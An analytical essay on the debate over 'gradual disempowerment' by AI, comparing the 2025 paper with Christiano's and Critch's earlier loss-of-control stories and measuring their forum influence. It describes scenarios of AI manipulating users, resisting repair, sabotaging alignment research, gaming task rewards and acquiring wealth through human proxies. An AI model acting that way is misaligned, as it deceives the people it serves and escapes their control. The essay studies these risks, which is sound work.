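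Commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's approving review, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, Duvenaud said the crux was the empirical question of whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might agree to stop, or they might compete to make binding threats first. Weaker states might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they suspect it would eventually ruin them. He said he wasn't certain. A commenter on LessWrong framed the question as a race between people's growing abilities to set up cooperation and to cheat on it, and guessed that cooperation would more likely than not win.

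Differences between the competitors are a further reason for doubt. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a short reply to the idea of personal AI representatives, points out that a corporation can design its AI systems to share information and follow one strategy, while a million individuals have a million AI systems with different goals. The individuals may therefore lose ground as a group even if each of their systems is as capable as any of the corporation's.

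This casts doubt on the hope that Greenblatt's self-interested owners would avoid the damage, but not on his conclusion that some of them stay in power, since they can do that without cooperating. He conceded much the same when he wrote that advice might not help with problems that require coordination.

### Krueger's two groups

Krueger clarified the disagreement about competition with a simple model. Two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, compete. Both begin with the humans in charge, and each then decides whether the humans should stay in charge for the next week. The humans in A tell their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B give their AI the same instruction, but only if they are certain to remain in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that A would survive and that its humans would no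 longer be in charge.

The result follows from the assumptions. B's AI works under a restriction that A's does not have, so it can at best match A's. Since only the stronger team survives, even a tiny handicap could eliminate B. The model does not show how large the handicap would be, or whether real competition would eliminate a team that is only slightly weaker.

Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive and proposed a different version:

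- A and B are AI companies at the start of a period of very fast progress.
- A only wants AI systems descended from its own to have power. B wants its humans to control as many resources as possible.
- Luck gives B a lead or a lag of up to three months, with every value in that range equally likely.
- Governments and everyone else do nothing.

If alignment is already solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does and still defer to its humans about how to use the resources in the long run. It also has to keep those humans alive, but Greenblatt thought this would take very few resources. B therefore has almost a 50% chance of winning, even if the winner takes everything.

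Greenblatt imagined a case where alignment is not solved and B stops for an extra month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. B now needs a lead of more than one month to finish first, and the chance of that is two in six. Halving this gives B a one in six chance of finishing first with aligned AI, a third of the original chance. The loss is large, but Greenblatt said it wasn't gradual disempowerment, because B had failed to align its AI and the people at A never cared about control.

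The result depends mostly on the length of the delay. On the same assumptions, a three-day delay would lower B's chance of finishing first only from 50% to about 48%. Greenblatt thought their main disagreement was that Krueger expected B to keep making sacrifices for safety indefinitely, while Greenblatt expected a one-time sacrifice.

An invented illustration shows how much depends on that. Two groups start with equal resources, and the careless group doubles its resources every year. The careful group either pays once or grows more slowly:

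| Cost to the careful group | Its share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 20% once, then grows equally fast | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Grows 90% in the first year, and the gap then halves every year | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Grows 90% every year | 37% | 26% | 7% |

The one-time loss is worse for the first few years, but a small gap that lasts does far more harm in the end, as with the cautious investors. The middle row shows that a loss can recur every year and still do little damage if it shrinks fast enough. Krueger's argument therefore works only if the recurring loss stays large relative to growth.

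The result depends on the number of doublings, and no economy could double every year for 50 years. If growth runs into physical limits after ten doublings, the careful group still has 37%. If the race consists of many rounds in which only the winner continues, as in Krueger's version, the table overstates how well the careful group does.

Krueger gave two reasons to expect alignment to remain a competitive disadvantage. First, even a perfectly aligned AI might tell its owners that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and they may say yes. If seven generations in a row carried that risk, the chance that all of them were aligned would be about 48%. Second, he expected assurance, meaning good evidence that a system is aligned, to stay extremely costly even if the systems were fine. Trusting a system without that evidence would be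 irresponsible, but the people who did so would win.

The point about assurance is the stronger of the two, because it holds even if alignment succeeds technically. A company may own a perfectly loyal AI and still be unable to tell it from a disloyal one, and the doubt returns with each new generation of systems. Greenblatt answered that early success might compound too. AI systems that actively try to preserve human control would help to align and check their successors, so he counted the risk of passing from one generation to the next only once. Neither of them had measurements. A commenter elsewhere put the chance of a zero alignment tax below 50%, but the model requires only a small or shrinking tax.

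Greenblatt also denied that a lasting alignment tax would vindicate the paper. He thought value drift was a more plausible result, with AI systems slowly coming to want something other than what their owners want. The story would then be about misalignment again, and competition would explain why nobody prevented it, much as in Shah's account of the 2021 stories. Krueger was content with a mixture of misalignment and competition. He was more interested in the case where alignment isn't perfectly solved and people can trade safety for performance, which he considered much more realistic, and he pointed out that nobody can assume alignment will be solved.

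### All humans or most humans

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, accepted that society's alignment with people depends on their labour and thought. What he doubted was that losing this would disempower everyone. He expected power to go to a few humans, or to plainly misaligned AI, and gave three conditions under which the paper's feedback loops looked less likely to him:

- AI systems do not lie egregiously to their users or tamper with what they can see.
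- No powerful society gives very productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is confident that they are aligned.
- No global war breaks out that threatens to destroy humanity.

If these conditions hold, the owners of capital are still human, know roughly what is going on and can redirect their AI labour. Politicians can still change a system with obviously bad results, and people can still choose what to read and watch. Roger agreed that any of the conditions would be hard to restore once lost. But he thought it might be better to work on the conditions directly, because losing one would be catastrophic in many scenarios besides this one.

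One of the paper's authors mostly agreed about the conditions and thought serious disempowerment could happen even if none of them failed completely. He said he had very little idea what his own shares were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies. Roger replied that shares are still among the best investments, and that ignorant shareholders get their money and can spend it on art or on filling the world with happy lizards if they want. Another commenter said more bluntly that history has plenty of dumb rich people who contributed neither labour nor thought and did fine.

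This shareholder objection challenges a central part of the 2025 argument. Implicit alignment explains why institutions serve people who work, but a rich heir has a legal claim on a company, which the company honours even though it needs nothing from the heir. For owners to lose as well, something has to break that claim or make it worthless. Roger asked for a simple caricature of how this could happen, ending with AI in control and no human happy with the result. He wanted to know how the shareholders lost their purchasing power and why, with everyone starving, no politician would win an election by promising to stop building gold statues of AI gods.

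A reader of Kulveit's follow-up made a similar request, citing Critch and Russell's *TASRA* as a model. The reader had liked *TASRA* and had hoped for an expanded and updated version, and saw the production web as the kind of evidence the newer paper lacked.

Duvenaud came closest to supplying a caricature in the thread under Mowshowitz's review, with a story about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, but other people and organisations in the city care only about their own growth and security. The representatives see what is coming but can't create wealth as fast as the others, so they become a small and weak constituency. Companies bid for the forest, the government taxes it, and even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

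The analogy shows how property owners can lose everything by legal means. But it leaves out what Roger wanted explained, because the city is already full of wealth that no monkey owns. In an economy where humans own all the companies, every successful bid for the forest enriches some human. The story needs an earlier step in which humans lose ownership of large amounts of wealth.

Another commenter argued that competition between firms would lead to disempowerment. In the commenter's example, company A spends $10,000 a month on one person and five AI workers, while company B spends the same amount on ten AI workers. Investors prefer B, and A goes bankrupt. Greenblatt did not object to this, because people own B. He agreed that everyone might soon be out of work, but he estimated that feeding all of humanity would cost about 1% of GDP, and less as the economy grows, so the owners could keep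 everyone else alive with little competitive disadvantage. The commenter noted that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would cost far more, and summarized the position as most humans losing control while some keep it.

The same commenter doubted that this would last. If countries compete as companies do, a nation that spends heavily on supporting its citizens may lose to one that spends only on power. A single ruler with a loyal AI would be fairly stable, but several rulers would face the same coordination problem as before. On this view, power concentration could be a step toward the outcome the paper describes, though each round of competition would still leave some human winners until one of them handed too much control to AI.

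Part of the dispute is about what counts as "existential". One commenter argued that if a billionaire took over the Earth, killed almost everyone and lived on with obedient AI, humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled, so the event would not be existential. Another reader found that disgusting. Matthew Barnett disagreed with both sides. He asked, under the copy of the paper that Kulveit and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, whether a peaceful decline in human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people regard that as a tragedy.

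Duvenaud still defended the main claim after the thread, in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025. He expected investors to ask why they should keep funding schools and universities when machines give a better return. That is a strong argument about workers, but it doesn't answer Roger's point about shareholders.

The author who answered Roger thought that the condition on AI rights was the most important of the three and would start to weaken first. If AI systems could own property, wealth could pass from humans to AIs without anyone breaking the law, a step missing from the monkey story. Greenblatt's side expects owners to resist this, and one commenter noted that AI with rights would be more expensive to use. But AI systems may not need formal rights. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could act through anyone willing to lend it a bank account and a legal identity,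 and the money would still belong to a human on paper.

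## How essays of 2025 and 2026 classified the older stories

Commenters on the 2025 paper mostly argued about whether its outcome could happen. Longer essays also classified the kind of story it told. Tom Davidson did so in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, posted on 15 August 2025, which he described as rough notes from a couple of days' work.

Davidson knew of no version of gradual disempowerment that would work without misaligned AI, disempower everyone, and be about as plausible as power-seeking AI or a coup carried out with AI. He therefore treated gradual disempowerment as "a useful lens" on misalignment and power concentration rather than as an important risk in its own right.

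He argued that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments can tax whatever is left. Humans would still have most of the money, so they would decide which cultural products sell. People who let AI exploit them would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Like Greenblatt, he thought the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would keep power, because truthful AI could warn them in time.

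A commenter doubted the claim about wages because companies in competitive markets sometimes earn more than their costs, invest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit but expected them to come close.

Davidson also suggested leaving most work on the problem until later, because a gradual danger gives people time to study it and respond. Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* is a reason to be careful about that advice, because in it the measured results look good for years, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, the systems resist repair.

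### Whether partial alignment could last

Davidson likened one version, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, to Christiano's "whimper". He took it more seriously than the rest but was still not convinced that it was plausible.

This version requires AI to stay only moderately aligned for years. If systems were badly misaligned, the scenario would become the usual takeover story, and Davidson thought the threat would not arise if they were very well aligned. He doubted that moderate alignment would last. While people were slowly losing influence, they would have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If the systems were aligned enough to make some progress, they would help build better aligned successors, and progress would speed up. If they made none, the reason might be deliberate sabotage, which is a form of power-seeking.

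Davidson also thought the systems might pursue reward on each task without caring whether the research succeeded, and without trying to hide this. He thought people would probably notice and try to fix it, but he allowed that this middle state might persist, or that people might solve the technical problem and then choose not to make AI truthful.

Christiano's argument about measurement suggests that the middle state could last longer than Davidson expected. The soundness of alignment research is much harder to measure than reviewers' approval of it, so systems trained on reviewers' ratings could produce a century's worth of persuasive papers and little progress, even without sabotage. Davidson's argument is strongest where people can test a method quickly, for instance by planting a known fault in a model and checking whether the method finds it. No such test exists for what people would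 want on reflection, which he listed as a difficulty that might last.

### Davidson's two attempts to rescue the threat

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of an argument he doubted. His first attempt assumes that AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power. About 20 companies in several rival blocs develop frontier AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Using misaligned systems brings big competitive advantages. People excuse their use by coming to believe that it's acceptable for AI to pursue its own preferences, that AI would make a worthy successor to humanity, or that what happens in 20 years doesn't matter. Careful investors keep some control for a while, but they also have to use misaligned AI to compete. In the end, the systems divert more than 99% of the value they produce to their own purposes, and people get the rest.

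Hundreds of officials, owners and senior laboratory staff would have to agree to stop this, and they have little selfish reason to do so because they don't expect to die. Rival governments also can't verify each other's AI. Verification would require one country's system to inspect the other's training data and code, but the other country refuses because it fears the system will pass on what it learns.

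The scenario combines the two older stories. Its machines resemble those in Part I, and competition spreads them much as it spreads automated companies in Critch's production web. Davidson thought the scenario was coherent but doubted that culture would change so much, because radical change often happens as an older generation dies, which he didn't expect here. A commenter replied that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, once they are unemployed and out of touch. The 2025 paper predicts that nearly everyone will lose influence in much the same way.

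Davidson's second attempt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Companies could sell truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery and governments prefer systems that justify what they are already doing. A company might deceive itself about its product, leaving its staff without honest advice. A few truth-seekers find aligned AI and keep their share of the world's wealth, which is below 1%. If everyone votes on what to do with the resources of space, they lose the vote.

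He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and AI that has to be truthful where people can check might well be truthful elsewhere.

The second attempt is closer to Christiano than its assumption suggests. In Davidson's account, the market follows what customers like in the short term, an easily measured proxy for what is good for them. Christiano's first example of such a gap is the difference between persuading people and helping them work out what is true. Customers favour the persuasive system in Davidson's scenario, as training does in Part I. The mechanism in Part I could therefore operate even after researchers had solved alignment, if hardly anyone bought the aligned systems.

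Davidson guessed that total disempowerment despite solved alignment was "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Part I of Christiano's story involves misaligned AI, so it falls on the likelier side of this comparison. One of the 2025 authors objected that a risk can be worth considering without being as plausible as power-seeking AI or coups, and Davidson agreed to qualify his wording.

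### How misaligned Christiano's machines are

In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit wrote that the debate needed a clearer definition of alignment. By "aligned" he meant roughly an AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't egregiously bad. Under that definition, he thought the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment required neither misalignment nor power concentration. If "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after long reflection, he agreed with Davidson. Davidson answered that if AI resolved such conflicts as well as a fairly competent human, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

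A commenter then asked whether the systems in Part I and in Christiano's 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, were substantially less aligned than Kulveit's definition required. The answer depends on which half of the definition counts. The financial adviser in the 2021 story runs a Ponzi scheme, and its client approves because the returns look good, but it isn't doing what the client wants. A developer can likewise approve of a system because its results look good. If the standard is approval, Christiano's machines could pass as aligned, and his stories would look structural. The machines fail Christiano's standard, which concerns what they are trying to do.

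One of the 2025 authors described a case that fits both readings. The author expected the alignment tax to be large, so people might know how to align AI but still deploy misaligned systems because "competitive pressures prevent people from adopting the solution". Davidson had already accepted a similar argument, though he preferred to call it competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI. By then the disagreement was partly about whether to name the story after the misaligned AI or the competitive pressure to use it.

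Another commenter thought that misalignment is more dangerous when people are economically irrelevant, because even fairly serious misalignment might not end in catastrophe if AI systems and institutions still needed them. Someone pointed out in reply that even terribly misaligned governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens.

This gives implicit alignment a role in Christiano's story too. A company that pursues profit by manipulating its customers still needs workers, and it needs customers healthy enough to earn money, which limits the harm a bad proxy can do. If machines replaced both the workers and the customers, the same proxy could do far more damage, even if it were no less accurate as a measure.

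### Essays that put the cause in society

Kulveit had criticised arguments of Davidson's kind six months earlier in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a personal account that he did not present as his co-authors' view. In a shell game, a swindler moves a pea between shells so that it is never under the one the player picks. Kulveit borrowed the term for alignment plans in which the hard part always happens in some component other than the one under discussion. Applied to gradual disempowerment, the trick is "shifting the burden" of maintaining human influence from one societal system to another. A commenter on the essay compared this to a "god of the gaps", with each specialist assuming that the solution will come from a field they understand less well.

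Davidson's argument relies on one system to protect the others, since he expects human wealth to keep both culture and the state under human influence. Kulveit replied that property and taxation depend on the state, so more depends on the state once wages disappear. Davidson thought incomes already depended completely on the state. Another participant, writing on Kulveit's behalf, answered that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

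That is a good answer, but the complaint about shell games can also be made against sound arguments, because some systems do protect others, as courts protect property. To show that an argument is a shell game, a critic also has to show that the protecting system is likely to fail.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued outright in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* that the danger is structural. He wrote that "the AIs need not be misaligned", and that they also need not disobey, misunderstand instructions, revolt or collude. He divided the danger into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in Phase 2 they have to keep control of the future while AI outperforms them at essentially everything.

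Mowshowitz also spelled out an assumption that he thought the economist Tyler Cowen had missed in his reply to the paper. Cowen expected humans to control AI because they would own all of it, but Mowshowitz expected owners to let their systems act autonomously, because doing so would be more efficient and owners who refused would be outcompeted. The boards in Critch's story face the same choice when they decide whether to keep meeting with their automated chief executive.

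The two phases may not come in order. One commenter who liked the review worried that readers would expect people to solve alignment first and deal with society later. People already feel patriotic about AI and want their own country to win, which makes Phase 1 harder. Mowshowitz's wording allows for some overlap, since he also considered worlds where people "solve alignment" without fully solving it.

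Another commenter argued that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility would solve. The commenter used the word for an AI that acts as an extension of its user, and explicitly set aside Christiano's sense of it. The commenter compared such an AI to prosthetic legs rather than a sedan chair carried by someone else, because the user would become more capable without having to hand decisions to a separate agent. The commenter admitted that this was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

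If the comment's proposal worked, it would remove one of the main difficulties in Critch's story. The board could keep up with the company because the board's thinking would have grown with the machine's. But rival boards could still race each other. The comment belongs with the misalignment reading, although its proposal requires much more from an aligned AI than obedience.

Duvenaud made the structural case at length in his 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded six days after Davidson's essay appeared. According to the published summary, humans will lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". Duvenaud estimated a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values.

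Duvenaud also argued that mass unemployment would make politics less liberal. If people live on government payments and the total is fixed, one group's gain is another's loss. They would also have far more time to protest, and AI could help them organise. Duvenaud thought that a state which allowed protest as freely as states do today would collapse, so any party in power would feel pressure to restrict civil liberties. Governments would no longer need people to move about freely for work, and they would be unlikely to let citizens have AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest. He conceded that politics might be less hostile if people could persuade the government to raise total payments.

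In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud used historical examples to explain how owners could lose too. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings with absolute power became figureheads. Kulveit had made a similar comparison in his reply to Davidson, noting that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government uses it.

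A commenter under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. The commenter thought this looked more like the traditional picture of AI takeover. Aristocrats are a better example for Duvenaud, since new wealth could grow up around them without anyone taking their land. But that wealth went to other people, so the case supports Davidson's point about power moving between humans. Duvenaud admitted that he didn't have a "slam-dunk story" for how humans would end up without even a small permanent income from the machine economy.

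### The posts of 2026

In January 2026 Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, published *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. It sorts AI failures into unilateral domination and competitive erosion. Domination includes both takeover by a misaligned AI and seizure of power by a human group. Gradual disempowerment is an example of erosion, in which humanity's capacity for collective steering dissolves through a series of locally rational concessions rather than being seized. This is the structural reading, and the essay links to Critch's 2021 post.

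Christiano's Part I is hard to place in this scheme because the scheme sorts stories by who ends up in charge, and Part I is about what training rewards. No single actor takes over, so it isn't a case of domination. But people lose control mainly because machines manipulate them and resist reform, which would be a problem even without strong competition.

Ammann also questioned whether human values must lose in a competitive world. AI systems acting as people's advocates could make it much easier to find agreements, negotiate terms and check that everyone keeps them. Groups that cooperate well might then outcompete groups that don't. In the essay's example, Alice starts with two units of resources and Bob with one, and both double their resources every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches each level only one year after she does.

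The example works only if Bob's resources grow as fast as Alice's. If his grew by only 90% a year, he would still be less than five years behind her after 50 years, but his share would have dwindled, as the cautious investors' did. The delay is a good guide to how well Bob lives, but not to how much influence he has.

Richard Ngo criticised this kind of bargaining in March 2026, in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He named Christiano, Hanson and Shulman among influential figures who "often apply economic abstractions to make forecasts" about advanced AI. In 2021 Ngo read Part I as a story about competition, then withdrew that reading. The 2026 essay doesn't revisit it. The essay describes Christiano by his method and is mainly about what such methods miss.

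Ngo uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He argues that economics handles threats and worst cases poorly. His example of economic thinking taken too far is AI-enabled bargaining on a huge scale, an idea that Ammann builds on. His discussion of land value taxes illustrates his concern. A community hub that owns its building may need very little income, but under such a tax it would owe as much as a commercial business on the same site and might have to move or close.

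People who lived on investments in an automated economy could be in a similar position, with plenty of money but no way to protect it if the law changed to their disadvantage. Part I of *What failure looks like* already warns about wealth that exists only on paper, so Ngo's description fits that essay less well than it may fit Christiano's forecasting in general.

Also in March 2026, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), linked to both Christiano's post and Critch's. Linking to both treats them as related but doesn't commit the writer to either reading. The title emphasizes competence instead of alignment or competition.

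The Effective Altruism Forum post on the preconditions of gradual disempowerment classifies Christiano's story as one about "misaligned AI", but the post itself describes something very like Part I of that story without AI. It argues that schools, the news media and government in the United States have come to pursue measurable, locally rewarded results at the expense of their broader purpose. For example, schools adopted digital technology because they could measure the operational savings, although nobody could yet verify the promised benefits to pupils. The historical evidence is loose, and other changes could explain much of the decline the post describes.

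### The structural reading before 2025

*What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk (and alignment is not the solution)* appeared on 2 February 2024, almost a year before the 2025 paper. The page for *What failure looks like* lists it among the posts that link there. Its title rejects the remedy implied by Christiano's condition about intent alignment, so at least one reader had separated his story from that remedy before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment under that name. The title also denies that the outcome is an existential risk, while the 2025 paper calls it existential. The title is only partial evidence for an early structural reading, because someone can deny that alignment is the solution without believing that competition is the cause.

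Clarke's 2020 footnote about a Part I failure with aligned AI and Ngo's 2021 competitive reading are firmer evidence, but the general idea is older than both. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and answers with the name of an ancient god, Moloch. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch listed that essay, with some reservations, as related to the production web. Ammann and Duvenaud both later described the danger as "Molochian".

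Readers already disagreed about whether the structural view helped. One reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* called it one of the most important posts on AI catastrophe because it showed that the problem "is not about agency". This reviewer made everyone they mentored on alignment study it. Another reviewer replied that most of the problem is about agency and that the post distracted people from it, citing the objections by Kosoy and Christiano, as Greenblatt did in 2025.

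A reviewer of *What failure looks like* described Part I as a story in which the whole economy takes off, and asked how "humane-aligned" the system would remain before it became competent enough to lock in its values. The reviewer was applying "aligned" to the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues later used "alignment" in the same way.

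## Did the older posts gain standing? Links, votes and shared authors

The essays of 2025 and 2026 that link back to Christiano and Critch can give the impression that gradual disempowerment revived two half-forgotten posts. Forum records allow a rough test. GreaterWrong shows a list under each post of the later posts and comments that link to it, with their dates and scores. The list for Christiano's *What failure looks like* dates from June 2026, and the one for Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* from August 2026. A hand count by year gives these totals:

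| Year | Christiano, all entries | Christiano, each post once | Critch, all entries | Critch, each post once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35 | 32 | – | – |
| 2020 | 50 | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 33 | 29 | 26 | 23 |
| 2022 | 63 | 54 | 39 | 33 |
| 2023 | 45 | 39 | 38 | 33 |
| 2024 | 26 | 25 | 16 | 14 |
| 2025 | 31 | 26 | 13 | 9 |
| 2026 (part) | 15 | 13 | 4 | 4 |

The "each post once" columns leave out extra copies, which are common because many authors publish the same text on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

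### Links to Christiano's post

Links to Christiano's post rose from 26 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, but almost all of the increase comes from duplicates, including one post about AI self-replication that appears three times. With each post counted once, links rose from 25 to 26. They continued at about the same pace in the early months of 2026. Links peaked in 2022, and every year since has been well below that peak.

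Of the 46 entries from 2025 and 2026, three mention gradual disempowerment in their titles: a comment under the paper, Kulveit's essay on shell games and Davidson's essay. All three are from 2025, which would have had 23 links without them, slightly fewer than 2024. Four of the 2025 links are older than the comment, which appeared on 30 January. One of these, a post called "Alignment Is Not All You Need", has a title that fits the structural reading and linked to Christiano four weeks before the debate began.

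The other titles vary widely in subject and include a funder's list of technical research it wants to support, a post on what failure looks like for animals, and a question about whether to train AI systems against the monitors that read their reasoning. Most people who linked to Christiano's post in these years seem to have used it as a general reference on AI risk, as people had since 2019. The post never went out of use, so these links were not a revival.

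### Links to Critch's post

Critch's post is the better candidate for a revival because links to it had fallen sharply by 2024, but they kept falling after that. Three of the posts that linked to it in 2023 scored above 250, while the highest score among those in 2025 was 25. It received four links in more than seven months of 2026, which suggests six or seven for the full year.

Lower forum activity could produce the same pattern, since fewer new posts would mean fewer links to everything. Comparing the two posts partly corrects for this. With duplicates removed, Critch's post had 85% as many links as Christiano's in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Unless forum users lost interest in Critch's kind of subject in particular, lower activity can't explain why links to his post fell faster. The post's age doesn't explain it either, since Christiano's is two years older.

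None of the 17 entries from 2025 and 2026 has "gradual disempowerment" in its title, but one of them, Ammann's essay on collective flourishing, discusses the idea at length. Counting titles therefore gives only a minimum for both posts.

The list also omits what was probably the most important use of Critch's post in the 2025 debate. Greenblatt objected to the paper by linking to comments that Kosoy and Christiano had left under the post. Greenblatt's comment is missing, probably because the list tracks links to the post and not to individual replies. The old argument against the production web reappeared more clearly in 2025 than the post itself did.

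These lists don't include citations in academic papers. The 2025 paper cites Critch and Russell's *TASRA* for the production web, so a reader who followed the reference might never see the forum post. Critch's idea could therefore gain readers without any new links to the post.

### How much a link is worth

A link shows that someone had a post in mind, but not their opinion of it. The 2024 post denying that Christiano's scenario was an existential risk counts as one link, and so does a comment beneath it. The highest-scoring entry on both lists, with 612 points, is a fundraising appeal for LessWrong and its conference venue. Five of the 2023 links to Critch's post come from posts and comments about LessWrong's annual review, and these had to mention the posts under review.

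Authors also link to their own posts. A commenter on *2022 and all time posts by pingback count* (2023), LessWrong's ranking of posts by incoming links, noted that the list would look pretty different without self-citations. The first entry in Critch's list, and the only one from 2020, is his own post on research areas. He published it four months before the post it links to, so he must have added the link later. His 2024 essay on working in healthcare accounts for two more entries because he posted it on two forums.

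These problems make the exact totals unreliable, but they don't hide a large revival of interest, which would have produced more links of every kind, including hostile ones and passing mentions.

### Votes and prizes before 2025

Each year LessWrong asks its users to review and vote on posts that are at least a year old, so that they can judge whether a post stayed useful after the first excitement. In the review of 2019 posts, 88 people voted on 116 posts. Arnold and Habryka's *2019 Review* (2021) lists Christiano's post first in the ranking by the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma. The moderators gave those voters more weight when choosing essays for a book.

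Some of the support for *What failure looks like*, which placed first, was for Part II rather than the slow half of the story. One reviewer found the post light on concrete detail but said that Part II in particular remained a good description of what they were trying to avert. Another reviewer didn't understand Part II at first but later came to see it as a "treacherous turn" spread across many systems instead of one. In a treacherous turn, AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. The 2025 paper uses Part II much less than Part I, so the post's high standing in 2021 partly rested on material that has little to do with gradual disempowerment.

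Critch's post competed in the review of 2021 posts. Users nominated 452 posts, 149 of them received at least one review, and 238 people voted. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) placed Critch's post 20th and Christiano's rival story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, 18th. The moderators awarded each post $400, and *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023) describes the awards at this level as judged by eye, with no clear gap between one post and the next. Voters therefore showed no clear preference between Critch's structural account and Christiano's misalignment account.

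A post's karma is harder to learn from. Critch's profile page showed 271 points and 64 comments for the production web post in September 2025. That is a high total, close to the 254 points that *Another (outer) alignment failure story* had in August 2026, but a single total can't show when the votes came in. Critch's 2020 post on research areas, whose karma was recorded twice, went from 204 points to 208 over roughly the same eleven months. Old posts evidently gain few votes even while people still link to them.

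The review was supposed to measure something different from popularity. Habryka wrote in the *2019 Review* that its results had shown little correlation with karma in either of its first two years, and took this as a sign that the review was worth the effort. A commenter on *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a post about the first of those reviews, calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and votes, or 0.425 without one unusual post. At the higher figure, karma would account for about 18% of the variation in the results. The commenter also raised another explanation, that some posts attract votes because they already have many. Christiano was already well known in 2019, so fame may have helped the post a little.

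The 2025 paper has not yet been through this process. LessWrong opened its review of 2022 posts on 5 December 2023, and its index of review posts, *lesswrong review*, lists 17 January 2024 as the start of voting. On that timetable, the review of 2025 posts would open in December 2026, with voting from January 2027. It is unclear whether that review has opened yet. The summary of the paper that Kulveit and colleagues posted in January 2025 should be eligible, and the reviews may show whether readers still consider its argument new two years later.

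### Courses and reading lists

Christiano's post had also become teaching material well before 2025. The link record for *What failure looks like* includes these:

- The October 2021 curriculum of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on AI risk.
- The August 2022 announcement of the Existential Risks Introductory Course.
- The 80,000 Hours profile on preventing an AI-related catastrophe, also from August 2022, and an Italian translation of it from January 2023. This is a different profile from the one on gradual disempowerment.
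- Two versions of a strategy curriculum from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published in March and October 2024.

Critch's post appears in the first MATS curriculum, but its link record doesn't list the second or any of the other three. A curriculum may link to a post only as optional reading, so these links don't prove that thousands of students studied Christiano's essay. But a newcomer who took one of these courses was more likely to encounter Christiano's account of slow failure than Critch's, and to encounter it as part of the case for alignment research.

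This may help explain why so many readers classified the 2025 paper by comparing it with Christiano's work. People tend to compare a new argument with the version they learned first. If courses had assigned the production web as often, more newcomers might have found the paper's emphasis on competition familiar.

### Authors who already knew the posts

Christiano in 2019, Critch in 2021 and six more researchers in 2025 all warned that people could lose control gradually, but they did not identify this danger independently.

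Krueger wrote the 2020 survey of research directions with Critch, the year before the production web appeared. Kulveit, the paper's first author, commented on Christiano's post soon after its publication, and the June 2022 announcement of Kulveit's research group on the alignment of complex systems linked to it. "The self-unalignment problem", which Kulveit published in April 2023, 21 months before the paper came out, links to both older posts. So at least two of the paper's six authors had known this line of thought for years.

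Researchers are supposed to build on earlier work, and the paper cites the work it draws on. But it would be a mistake to treat the paper's agreement with that work as a second piece of evidence as strong as the first.

An invented example shows how large that mistake can be. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A well-informed writer then endorses it, and the reader thinks the endorsement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second, equally reliable writer who reached the same view independently would triple the odds again, to 9 to 4, or about 69%. But if the second writer only repeats the first, the reader should stay at 43%.

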